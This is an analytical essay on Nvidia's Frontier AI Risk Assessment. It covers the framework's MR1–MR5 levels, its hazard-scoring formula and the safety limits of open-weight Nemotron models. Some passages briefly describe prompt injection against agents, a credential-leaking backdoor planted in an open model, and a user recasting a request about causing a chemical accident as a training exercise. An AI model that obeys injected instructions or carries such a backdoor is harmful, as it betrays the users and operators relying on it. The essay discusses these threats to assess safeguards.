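# Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment and its open Nemotron models

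## Nvidia as a model developer and the safety frameworks promised at Seoul

Nvidia is an American technology company best known for the graphics processors on which AI developers train and run most of their large models. It also trains its own models and publishes many of them for anyone to download. Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company sorts its AI products by risk, scores the hazards of each, and decides who must approve the riskier ones. The document is a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. Nvidia promised to publish one when it joined a voluntary agreement that AI companies first made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

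### Nemotron and open weights

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of language models, AI systems that take in text (and, in recent versions, images) and produce text. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026), a post on Nvidia's own blog, presents it as a package of open models, datasets and training recipes for developers who build agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Nvidia brings out new generations quickly. *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) reported on the 3.5 generation in mid-October 2026, and on 1 December Nvidia announced that the first Nemotron 4 model would come out in early 2027. The company also publishes models for simulated worlds, driving, robotics and biology.

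A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are adjusted during training to improve the model's output. Anyone with a copy of the file has the model. Many developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which lets the developers log what people ask, filter the answers, suspend accounts, or replace the model with a safer one. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter its weights within the terms of the licence. Hintze's *KI-Agenten auf Speed* explains that Nvidia releases the Nemotron weights together with some of the training data and methods, so that people with the necessary hardware can run the models locally and use them commercially.

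Publishing weights is hard to reverse because every download is a complete copy. Nvidia can remove the file from its own page, but it cannot delete, and usually cannot see, the copies on other people's disks or the altered versions they have made and shared. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), a post by a data company that has trained Nemotron models to be safer, describes an analyst at a defence agency who runs an open-weight model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst asks for a summary of public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one, presenting the request as a training exercise. The developer cannot detect this, so any safeguard against a harmful answer must already be in the model or in software that the agency has installed around it.

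Simkin and colleagues concede that there are fewer opportunities to mitigate risks once a model is available for download. The emergency measures they list include rolling a model back to an earlier version, withdrawing it from the market and deleting it. These work on servers that Nvidia controls but do not affect copies already downloaded. A licence can forbid certain uses, but someone intent on misuse will ignore it. Briski recommends the models for the same freedom that makes them hard to safeguard, since organisations can customise them with local data and deploy them on infrastructure they control.

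### What the signatories promised

On 21 May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Nvidia. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. Each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains the full text in eight numbered paragraphs.

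Most of the Seoul commitments depend on thresholds. Signatories promised to set out the points at which a severe risk from a model, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". They also promised to explain how they chose these points, give specific examples, and monitor how close their models were to reaching them. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the research nonprofit METR, reproduces a fairly clear example from OpenAI's framework. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry when it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. "Meaningful" and "sufficiently" are open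 to interpretation, but testers know what kind of capability to look for.

Signatories also promised to explain how they would choose and apply mitigations, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing it against theft, and what they would do if a model crossed a threshold. They may continue developing or deploying that model only if they assess that the risk left after mitigation would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they promise to stop work on the model and not to release it.

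The company makes this assessment itself. The promise to stop can bind a company only if its thresholds are clear enough for somebody to tell when a model has crossed one, which is presumably why the drafters added that it should be possible to assess whether a breach has occurred.

On accountability, the signatories agreed to develop internal governance, assign roles and responsibilities, and provide enough resources for the work. They agreed to publish how they were carrying out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also agreed to explain how, if at all, governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework.

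The Seoul commitments seem to have been written mainly for closed models. Their passages on securing weights cover only proprietary or unreleased ones, so if a company plans to publish its weights, they protect the model only until release. After that, safety depends almost entirely on whether the decision to release was right, and that decision depends on the thresholds.

### From promise to published framework

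METR introduced the idea of such a framework in 2023, before the Seoul summit, and the first company policy followed that September. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a review from the nonprofit SaferAI, gives a fuller account of what a framework should contain. A company should identify its risks, including ones that nobody has yet listed, state the most risk it will accept, specify safeguards in advance, and settle who makes decisions and who checks them. The review makes a good argument for writing down the acceptable level of risk. A company that leaves it unstated still sets a level implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders then have no reference point for noticing that standards have slipped. The review's criteria come from industries like aviation and nuclear power, which learned much of what they know from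 accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn in that way.

Frameworks have since gained some legal force. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI with systemic risks can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's law SB 53 requires "large frontier developers" to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, describes a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above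 $500 million in the previous calendar year. Nvidia's revenues are many times that threshold, so its duties under the law depend on how much computation went into its models. Simkin and colleagues consider computation a poorer guide to risk than a model's use, capability and autonomy.

Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments late. The web page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records one amendment, which added further organisations on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that day that they were Nvidia, the Californian company Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Signatories were supposed to have published their frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened three days later.

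Nvidia nonetheless published a framework, which several earlier signatories did not. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies in its March 2025 edition, including Nvidia's. Stelling and colleagues still found twelve when they reviewed the field in December, out of twenty signatories. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, treats the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on devices.

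### Nvidia's document

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, by Barnaby Simkin, Nikki Pope, Leon Derczynski and Christopher Parisien, is written as a research paper, with an abstract and several dozen footnotes. It describes how Nvidia's existing risk framework for all its products would apply to frontier models. Under that framework, a camera system that counts stock in a shop goes through the same procedure as a language model. This broad scope is probably why, as METR notes, Nvidia's framework emphasises risks specific to particular domains, while most others concentrate on catastrophic risks.

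The procedure has two parts. In the design phase, staff make a Preliminary Risk Assessment (PRA), which assigns the product a model risk level from MR1 to MR5 and determines which sections of the Detailed Risk Assessment (DRA) are mandatory and which are only recommended. In the DRA, they specify the product's use, list its hazards, score each one, choose controls and estimate the residual risk. They record the results in the model card, which Nvidia publishes with a model to describe its uses, limits, training and test results. Simkin and colleagues single out four hazards for frontier models: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; persuasion and manipulation; and discrimination at scale.

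According to the abstract, however, Nvidia has no frontier models under development. Whether that is true depends on the definition. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Simkin and colleagues use nearly the same wording but leave out "match", defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. A new model that only matched the best existing models would therefore be frontier AI under the commitments, but not under a literal reading of Nvidia's framework.

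This may only be loose drafting, but it narrows the class of models to which the strictest provisions automatically apply, and Nvidia's ambitions have grown since. In its December 2026 announcement, Nvidia promises "frontier accuracy" on agentic tasks from Nemotron 4 Super. This is a marketing phrase about one group of tasks, and Hintze points out that there are no independent benchmarks yet, so it does not prove that Nvidia is building a frontier model in either sense. Still, it gives Nvidia reason to revisit the 2025 sentence in which it disclaimed frontier models altogether.

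The title page of Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment reads "Applicable from August 2025", but METR had listed a Nvidia document with the same name and web address in March. Some version therefore existed at least five months before that date. Nvidia may have revised the file and kept the same address, or it may only have given the existing text a later effective date.

Differences between METR's two editions suggest that Nvidia may have revised its framework. In both, METR checks every policy for nine elements. In March it found three of them in Nvidia's document: security for model weights, safeguards at deployment, and provision for updates. In December it also found accountability and conditions for halting development, and the current text has matching passages on separate risk teams with authority to intervene in product launches and on mechanisms to pause development. But METR may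 have read more generously the second time. In December it also began to credit Cohere, another signatory, with deployment safeguards, and it noted no new version of Cohere's policy. Its index has a "last updated" field for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but only a publication field for Nvidia. METR's summary of Nvidia's four frontier hazards and its criteria for sorting models is the same in both editions, so the core of the framework almost certainly dates from early 2025, though the governance passages could be later.

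At Seoul, the signatories agreed to publish and explain any changes to their approaches. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* has no version number or record of changes. Stelling and colleagues criticize the same omission across the industry, because without such a record outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adjustment from a weakening.

Simkin and colleagues wrote that Nvidia would regularly review and update the framework. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the date on the title page, no successor is publicly known. In October 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft jointly issued *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, which Scale AI describes as a taxonomy of the risks that enterprises take on when they deploy such models, with evaluations to measure them. The December announcement added Model Risk Bench, a tool companies can use to check models for problems with cybersecurity,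 privacy, content, bias and human-AI interaction. Both are for companies that deploy models, whereas the 2025 framework covers what Nvidia itself must do before it releases one.

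## Sorting models into five risk levels by use, capability and autonomy

Nvidia's procedure starts with the Preliminary Risk Assessment (PRA), which Simkin and colleagues call an initial filter. Before there is a model to test, staff give scores from 1 to 5 for where the product will operate, what they want it to do, and how much it will do without human involvement. These scores determine the model risk (MR) level.

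The table below gives Nvidia's examples for each score. Simkin and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive, so staff may well work from a longer one.

| Criterion | MR1 | MR2 | MR3 | MR4 | MR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use case | Retail, entertainment, or no intended industry | Manufacturing, financial services, education or agriculture | Healthcare, robotics, transportation or politics | Defense and security | (blank) |
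| Capabilities | Object detection, clustering, recommendation engine or machine translation | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning or text generation | Molecule discovery or image manipulation | A wide variety of distinct capabilities, or biometric identification | Undefined capabilities in wide variety |
| Level of autonomy | Inference API (user interface optional) | Agent, deterministic | Agent, non-deterministic | Autonomous agent that a human oversees | Autonomous agent that needs no approval from the user |

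An inference API is a web service that runs an input through the model and returns the output. A deterministic agent always takes its steps in the same order, but in a non-deterministic agent the model's output can change what happens next.

The last cell of the top row is also empty in Nvidia's document. A product can reach MR5 only through its capabilities or autonomy, because no listed use, including military use, is enough by itself.

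### The highest score sets the level

Nvidia does not add or average the three scores. It takes the highest:

MR level = max(use, capability, autonomy)

A low score on one criterion therefore cannot offset a high score on another. Only the highest score counts, so a product that scores 4 on one criterion and a product that scores 4 on three are both MR4.

Simkin and colleagues illustrate the criteria with object detection, the task of finding and labelling things in an image. A detector that monitors stock in a shop scores 1 for use and 1 for capability. If it only reports what is on the shelves, it also scores 1 for autonomy, and the product is MR1. If a hospital uses the same type of model to detect surgical instruments, the use score rises to 3 because a mistake could injure a patient, and the product becomes MR3.

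In their other shop example, a detector monitors the entrances as part of a fully autonomous agent. Simkin and colleagues say that this raises its risk category, but not by how much. The table gives a score of 5 to an agent that acts without user approval, so the shop-door system is, oddly, MR5. That is two levels above the detector in the operating theatre and the same level as the most capable general-purpose models in the world. Adding human oversight would only lower it to MR4. A sensible assessor might not call a door camera an autonomous agent, but Nvidia's own example treats it as part of one.

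Such results are likely because 73 of the 100 possible combinations of scores fall in the top two levels. The table has four filled cells for use and five each for capability and autonomy. One combination gives MR1, seven give MR2, 19 give MR3, 37 give MR4 and 36 give MR5. Real products are not spread evenly across these combinations, and a factory camera with no agent attached will stay near the bottom. But as companies build more models into agents, more products will end up in the top two levels, where the rule does little to distinguish them.

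Simkin and colleagues rate an automated vehicle's perception module, the part that recognises the road and what is on it, at MR3, the score for transportation. They say it would stay there even with perfect perception and redundancy. This rating holds only if Nvidia's staff treat the module as a separate product from the vehicle, because a complete driverless car turns without human approval and would score 5 for autonomy.

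Levels can also change after the first assessment. Staff repeat the assessment if, for example, they significantly modify a component, operating conditions change or a severe hazard occurs, but Nvidia has not published the thresholds for doing so. If a product's intended use changes from transportation to defence, its level rises from MR3 to MR4 because its other scores are all 3 or lower, and a business unit leader must approve the new version before release. A language model that already scored 4 for its capabilities could remain at MR4 if its use changed from answering customers' questions to military planning.

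### Mitigations, restrictions and the operational design domain

The perception module stays at MR3 because of a general rule that typical mitigation measures should not reduce the initial MR score. This is a good rule because the MR level determines how closely people examine a product's safeguards. If a team could lower the level by promising strong safeguards, it would avoid the scrutiny that might show the safeguards were weak.

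Simkin and colleagues make one exception, which allows restrictions on use to lower a model's level, for example from MR5 to MR4. Staff first describe the operational design domain (ODD), the specific conditions under which the product is meant to work. They evaluate the model under those conditions, then add technical restrictions that prevent its use outside them. They must also identify any features of the domain that are relevant to the model's predictions but that they cannot measure or label, because these leave a gap in the evaluation.

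The concept of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from automated driving, where an ODD might cover motorways in daylight and dry weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending it to more general AI systems and compares it to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. According to the paper, most audits of algorithms look at a system's general properties without considering where it will operate. Nvidia deserves some credit for taking that into account.

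An ODD is much harder to write for a language model than for a car. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that general models will need a new taxonomy of conditions. Simkin and colleagues say that the ODD for an image model should describe the visual characteristics of its surroundings, but they offer no equivalent for text. An ODD for text could list the languages, subjects and kinds of user, but that list would not stop a bank's chatbot from answering a customer's question about explosives. Preventing that depends on the technical restriction.

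The one-level drop fits the capability row fairly well. If Nvidia has tested a model in a narrow domain and confined it there, its capabilities are no longer undefined for practical purposes, and "distinct" capabilities score 4. But an ODD does not change an autonomy score of 5. Because the highest score sets the model's risk level, an unsupervised agent with undefined capabilities would have to be both confined to a domain and overseen by a human to drop to MR4.

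Nvidia has not explained how to distinguish a restriction, which can lower a model's risk level, from an ordinary mitigation, which cannot. Later in the document, Simkin and colleagues list limits on a model's inputs, and on its ability to browse the web or set its own sub-goals, as ways to mitigate a hazard. They also list human oversight, although in the table it is the difference between MR5 and MR4. A filter that rejects off-topic requests could count as a restriction or a mitigation. The classification matters because MR5 models need approval from an independent committee, while MR4 models need it from a business unit leader. How long a restriction lasts also matters, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

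### Rating a language model

Suppose Nvidia plans to publish a general language model as a file for anyone to download. The model is not designed for a particular industry, so it scores 1 for use. The autonomy row has no cell for model files, even though Simkin and colleagues list them among Nvidia's main types of product. The closest match is an inference API, which also scores 1. The MR level then depends entirely on the capability row.

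Three of the descriptions in that row would be true of almost any such model. It generates text, which scores 2. It can also translate, summarise, write code and solve mathematical problems, so it has a wide variety of distinct capabilities, which scores 4. Nobody has a complete list of what it can do, so it also has undefined capabilities, which scores 5. Engineers need only document their evaluation results for a model at MR2, while a model at MR5 needs a full risk assessment and the committee's approval.

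Perhaps assessors are supposed to choose the highest description that fits. "Text generation" would then cover only narrow products, such as a tool that writes catalogue captions, and every general language model would be MR5. This is probably the best reading, because Simkin and colleagues put frontier models at MR5 on the grounds that they operate in an undefined domain and may have adversarial capabilities. However, they state the highest-score rule for the three criteria and do not say whether it also applies within a row.

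Even on that reading, it is unclear when capabilities count as distinct. A team could list forty tasks in the model card and argue that the capabilities are now defined, while another team with an identical model and no list would have to choose MR5. It also seems odd to treat the lack of an intended industry as the lowest risk in one row and the lack of defined capabilities as the highest in another, when both often follow from the same decision to build a general-purpose model.

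Stelling and colleagues praise Nvidia's MR levels as well defined. The levels are well defined when applied to a camera that counts boxes, but less so when applied to a language model.

The capability row also barely distinguishes models by skill. "Text generation" covers both a 2019 model that loses coherence after a paragraph and one that can find security flaws in an operating system. Other companies' capability thresholds usually specify a dangerous ability and the level at which it becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gives an example from Meta, "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where it could help someone develop a biological weapon. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published policies, but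 not in Nvidia's.

The same report notes that risk management in industries like aviation focuses mostly on product safety and accidental failure, whereas frontier AI frameworks pay more attention to deliberate misuse. Much of Nvidia's table follows the older product-safety approach. Healthcare and transportation score higher than retail because errors in those fields hurt people. That is a sensible way to rate a detector, but it is less helpful when the danger comes from someone using the model for a purpose Nvidia never intended.

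A model's capabilities can also change after its designers assess it. In August 2026, NVIDIA reported that its AVO research project had raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, from 30% to 100%. The gain came from the surrounding agent system, which manages what information the model receives, which tools it can use and how it recovers from mistakes. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people will build such systems later, and the capability and autonomy scores from the design phase will not reflect what they achieve.

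Nvidia's own security specialists also give a good reason to doubt the autonomy row. Nvidia's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, a post for software developers, has a similar scale with four levels. At level 0, a user's request triggers one call to one model. Level 1 systems make several calls in a fixed order, and at level 2 the model can choose between branches at set points. At level 3 it decides freely which tools to use, when to revise its plan and when to stop.

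According to the post, higher autonomy levels "do not inherently represent increasing risk". They make a system less predictable, which matters because of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. At levels 1 and 2, engineers can trace every path the attacker's text might take. At level 3, the number of paths typically grows exponentially with the number of steps. The potential harm depends mostly on the agent's tools. An attacker who gains control of an agent that can send email, make purchases or move a robot could do serious harm. Without such tools, the main risk is misinformation, even if the agent is highly autonomous.

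The PRA table doesn't account for the tools an agent can use, so an unsupervised agent that sorts a shop's product reviews scores 5, while a non-deterministic agent that can spend the shop's money scores 3. The PRA also builds human approval of sensitive actions into the level, whereas NVIDIA's security post treats it as a security control that developers can add at any of the higher levels. The post's approach is better because it lets an assessor judge separately how predictable an agent is and how much damage it could do.

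### Two definitions of a frontier model

Simkin and colleagues use the term "frontier model" in two ways. In their summary, a model qualifies only if it exceeds all its rivals. In their discussion of ODDs, they equate frontier models with MR5, so a model qualifies if it has a wide variety of undefined capabilities or high levels of autonomy, regardless of how it compares with other models.

The comparative definition fits the PRA poorly. Staff make the assessment in the design phase, but they cannot know whether a model will beat all others until they have trained it, and by then a competitor may have released a better one. Nvidia's definition also leaves out models that only equal their best rival, which the Seoul definition covers, even though such models could help a criminal just as much.

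The MR5 definition can at least be applied early, but it is far too broad for the word "frontier". It would cover both the autonomous shop-door camera and a small chatbot that runs on a phone. The chatbot has undefined capabilities in the ordinary sense, but it is not state of the art.

This affects how much can be inferred from Nvidia's statement that it had no frontier models under development. The statement was plausible in 2025 if "frontier" meant comparable to the best models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Under the MR5 definition, it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's training of general-purpose language models for use in agents, unless Nvidia classed all of their capabilities as distinct. Simkin and colleagues add to the confusion by calling for restricted access to weights before deployment when a model "shows capabilities of frontier AI models", which could easily include a model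 that matches the best but does not beat them.

No definition of the frontier is perfect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, uses a twelve-month threshold but acknowledges that time-based thresholds have problems. It suggests these problems partly explain why regulators more often use thresholds based on money or computing power. Nvidia could still remove most of its own difficulty by using one definition throughout.

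### Training compute as an alternative

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings additional obligations. A Biden administration executive order, since withdrawn, required developers to report safety test results for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's framework has no compute threshold. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified method has "known challenges around reliability", but believe that use, capability and autonomy are a better proxy for risk than compute.

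*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* does not say what the reliability problems are. An obvious one would be that two teams could give the same product different risk levels, which could easily happen with a language model. The paper also gives no argument against using compute, only a footnote citing the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks. That brief describes capability thresholds as current best practice, but leaves the comparison with compute, and the strengths and weaknesses of each, to future briefs.

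The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) compares compute and capability thresholds, and it supports Nvidia only in part. The Forum calls compute an imperfect proxy, "at best" an initial filter, because a compute threshold could miss small models with harmful abilities and give evaluators too many large, harmless ones to assess. It considers capability thresholds a more direct indicator, but by this it means thresholds for specific dangerous abilities, such as giving clear instructions for synthesising a lethal pathogen. Nvidia's capability row has no such thresholds, so the Forum's preference does not apply to it.

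Nvidia's scepticism about compute thresholds has plenty of other support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, a serious objection for a company whose products range from object detectors to language models. The report adds that more efficient algorithms would force regulators to update a threshold very often, and that compute doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. Nvidia is right to rate a surgical detector as riskier than a shop's stock counter, even though the detector needs little compute to train.

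*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several ways developers can get more capability without more training compute, or with much less of it. They can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation) or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. They can also spend more compute when the model runs, for instance by letting it reason at length or generate many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing threshold regimes it examined addressed compute spent running models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

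The main argument for using compute is that it is hard to manipulate. For a conventional language model, engineers commonly estimate six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. With twice as much text, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold. Two teams that know the size of the model and its training data will get the same answer, even if one calls its capabilities distinct and the other calls them undefined.

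*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also notes that developers can estimate compute before they build the model, and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. Having an estimate that early would suit an assessment at the design stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for international thresholds at which development would pause, supports using compute for similar reasons. It also argues against relying on capability tests instead, because evaluators cannot test for every risk that an advanced system might pose.

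Researchers disagree about whether to use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some favour well-designed thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside measures that track risk more closely. It suggests that thresholds based on both compute and evaluation results might work better than those based on either alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring compute also accepts it as one of several triggers for testing a model's capabilities directly.

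Nvidia's factors work better than compute for products with a known job, because the harm these products can do depends heavily on where people use them. The factors have little advantage for a general language model that anyone can download. Nvidia does not know where people will use it or how much autonomy they will give it, and the capability score depends on how the model is described. Nvidia could keep its table and add compute as a second trigger, so that any general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations would be rated MR5. The shop cameras would keep their current level, and a team could not lower a large language model's level by describing it as a text generator.

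## Scoring each hazard from 1 to 64

Once a product has an MR level, Nvidia's staff use the DRA to score each hazard, or particular way the product could do harm, from 1 to 64. They score it again after choosing controls. Simkin and colleagues want the scores to help engineers compare very different harms, such as a safety failure and a biased decision, and make informed trade-offs between them. The scores help with some of these comparisons, but they are unreliable for comparing common harms with rare catastrophes, which is the comparison that matters most for frontier models.

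### Five components and the V-model

The first of the DRA's five components is the use case specification, in which staff describe the product's objectives, architecture, development process and operational design domain, and the people it affects.

The second is hazard identification. Nvidia keeps a repository of potential hazards and links each one to the assets involved. It built this from stakeholder consultations, market data and public collections of incident reports, such as the AI Incident Database. Incident reports are a good source for harms that have already happened, but they contain little about unprecedented catastrophes. Simkin and colleagues recognise this, and say that for frontier models staff must also consider "speculative risks" and stress-test the model against extreme but plausible scenarios.

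Staff then score each hazard (risk analysis). Engineering teams choose their own controls to reduce it (risk mitigation), because Nvidia considers it infeasible to prescribe a control for each hazard across so many products. In the last component, risk evaluation, staff compare the residual risk with the initial risk and document any trade-offs between the company's Trustworthy AI principles, which it derives from human rights and law.

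Nvidia fits these steps into a V-model, a way of organising engineering work that pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. Engineers break the product's purpose down into increasingly detailed requirements on the left side of the V, then test the results on the right, from the smallest parts up to the whole product. Nvidia uses one V for the complete system, one for the model and one for the dataset, and teams repeat them as the product matures or new hazards emerge.

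For the hospital's surgical-instrument detector, a system requirement might be that a nurse gets an alert if a clamp is missing before the surgeon closes the wound, which a mock operation would test. The model would need to recognise a clamp half covered by a cloth, which engineers can test on photographs it has not seen. The dataset would need enough labelled pictures of half-covered clamps, which somebody can count. Pairing requirements with tests quickly exposes any requirement that nobody knows how to test, such as "does not help anyone do serious harm" for a general language model.

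Some products have no system V. Nvidia defines a system as a set of integrated components that provides an end-to-end service, typically with a clear purpose. A driverless car is a system, but a model file isn't, nor is a container, which packages a model with the software it needs to run. If a model has no specific use, staff apply controls only to the model and its data, and record their assumptions in the model card. Nvidia takes a hybrid approach to the web services where people try its models. These have no defined use either, but Nvidia runs the servers, so it can log or limit requests. A downloadable Nemotron model goes through the DRA without the outer layer of design and testing, because whoever downloads it will build that layer.

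### The formula and its permitted values

Simkin and colleagues define risk as likelihood × severity × observability. Written out in full, the formula is:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Staff choose one rating for each of the five attributes.

| Attribute | Permitted ratings |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
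| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Higher numbers are always worse, so a detectability rating of 2 means the hazard is very hard to detect. A latent fault stays hidden until something sets it off. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, describes how researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery hid such a fault, a backdoor, in a small open model. The model handed over a software project's credentials when it encountered a particular trigger. The researchers warned that almost nothing a company runs today would detect such a backdoor.

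The lowest possible score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. No hazard on the list can score zero, which fits Nvidia's view that nobody can eliminate risk entirely.

The scores between these limits are unevenly spaced. The 324 possible combinations of ratings produce only 36 different scores, the highest four of which are 36, 40, 48 and 64. Only 18 combinations score more than 32. A hazard with a score of 30 therefore scores higher than about 90% of the possible combinations, even though 30 is just below the middle of the scale.

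In their prose definition, Simkin and colleagues confusingly call the third factor "controllability", the ability to control or detect an event, but the formula contains only detection and prediction. It leaves out whether anyone can stop a harm once it is detected. If someone strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and shares the result openly, Nvidia may find the altered copy easily and still have no way to withdraw it. The formula would give this hazard the best possible rating for detectability and add nothing for the lack of control.

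The formula usefully requires engineers to specify which rating a control will change, so they cannot simply claim that the control "reduces risk". Simkin and colleagues organise most of their mitigation measures by the attribute they affect. Filters lower frequency, incident plans shorten duration, and human approval of important decisions slows onset.

### The disinformation example

Nvidia scores one example hazard, in a template for documenting a risk analysis. In the example, an adversarial prompt causes a model to produce disinformation. The initial score is 49, and the residual score is 5 after three controls that reduce the hazard's likelihood, slow its onset and make it easier to detect. Simkin and colleagues do not give the ratings behind either score.

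No combination of permitted ratings gives 49. The nearest possible score is 48, and the next one up is 64. The 49 may be a typo or left over from an older version of the scale. The one-point difference hardly matters, but Nvidia's only worked example does not follow from its own table.

A drop from 48 to 5 is possible. One way to get there is:

before controls: 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48

after controls: 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5

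Here the hazard stays intermittent and random, but its frequency falls from high to very low, its onset slows from instantaneous to rapid, and it changes from a latent fault to an easily detectable one.

Only one other route from 48 to 5 changes just these three attributes. It starts with a permanent, uniform hazard and goes from 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) to 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1). In both routes, the frequency has to fall from 4 to 1. In the first route, that divides the score by 4, while the slower onset divides it by 1.5 and the better detection by 1.6. The residual score would be 15 if the control on likelihood only brought the frequency down to medium, and 20 if it had no effect.

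The low residual score therefore depends mainly on the claim that blocking toxic prompts turns a high-probability hazard into a very improbable one. That is a strong claim about a single filter, and Nvidia does not say what evidence would justify it. The four frequency ratings have no percentages, so two teams with the same test results could choose different ratings.

Scale AI has published measurements for Nemotron that show the difficulty. Its FORTRESS benchmark scores a model's responses to 500 dangerous prompts, and a lower score is better. Additional safety training reduced Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's score from 25.8 to 15.3 (about 41%) when the model reasoned before answering, and from 56.4 to 38.1 (about 32%) when it did not. An assessor using Nvidia's table could reasonably treat either reduction as a fall from high to medium, or as no change.

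The benchmark also has limitations. Scale AI designed both the test and the training, and the score does not measure how often real users will send dangerous prompts. But it gives other people a figure they can check and dispute. It also measures a drawback of the training, which made the reasoning version refuse 12.5% of harmless lookalike prompts, up from 8%. Nvidia's formula does not account for this drawback, although staff could record it as a trade-off in the final evaluation.

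Simkin and colleagues do not specify how low a product's residual score must be before release. A score of 5 is clearly better than 48, but the published procedure does not establish whether 5 is low enough or 15 is too high.

### Severity without the number of victims

The most serious problem with the formula is that severity combines only how long a harm lasts and how quickly it starts, ignoring how many people it hurts and how badly. An AI system that irretrievably deletes one person's holiday photographs and one that causes an explosion killing a thousand people would both get a severity of 2 + 2 = 4, because both harms are permanent and instantaneous.

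The table allows a direct comparison between a catastrophe and a more ordinary harm. Neither of these calculations is Nvidia's, but both use its permitted values:

- A catastrophe that is very unlikely, permanent, sudden, latent and random scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16.
- A bias that is frequent, permanent, gradual, hard to detect and uniform scores 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20.

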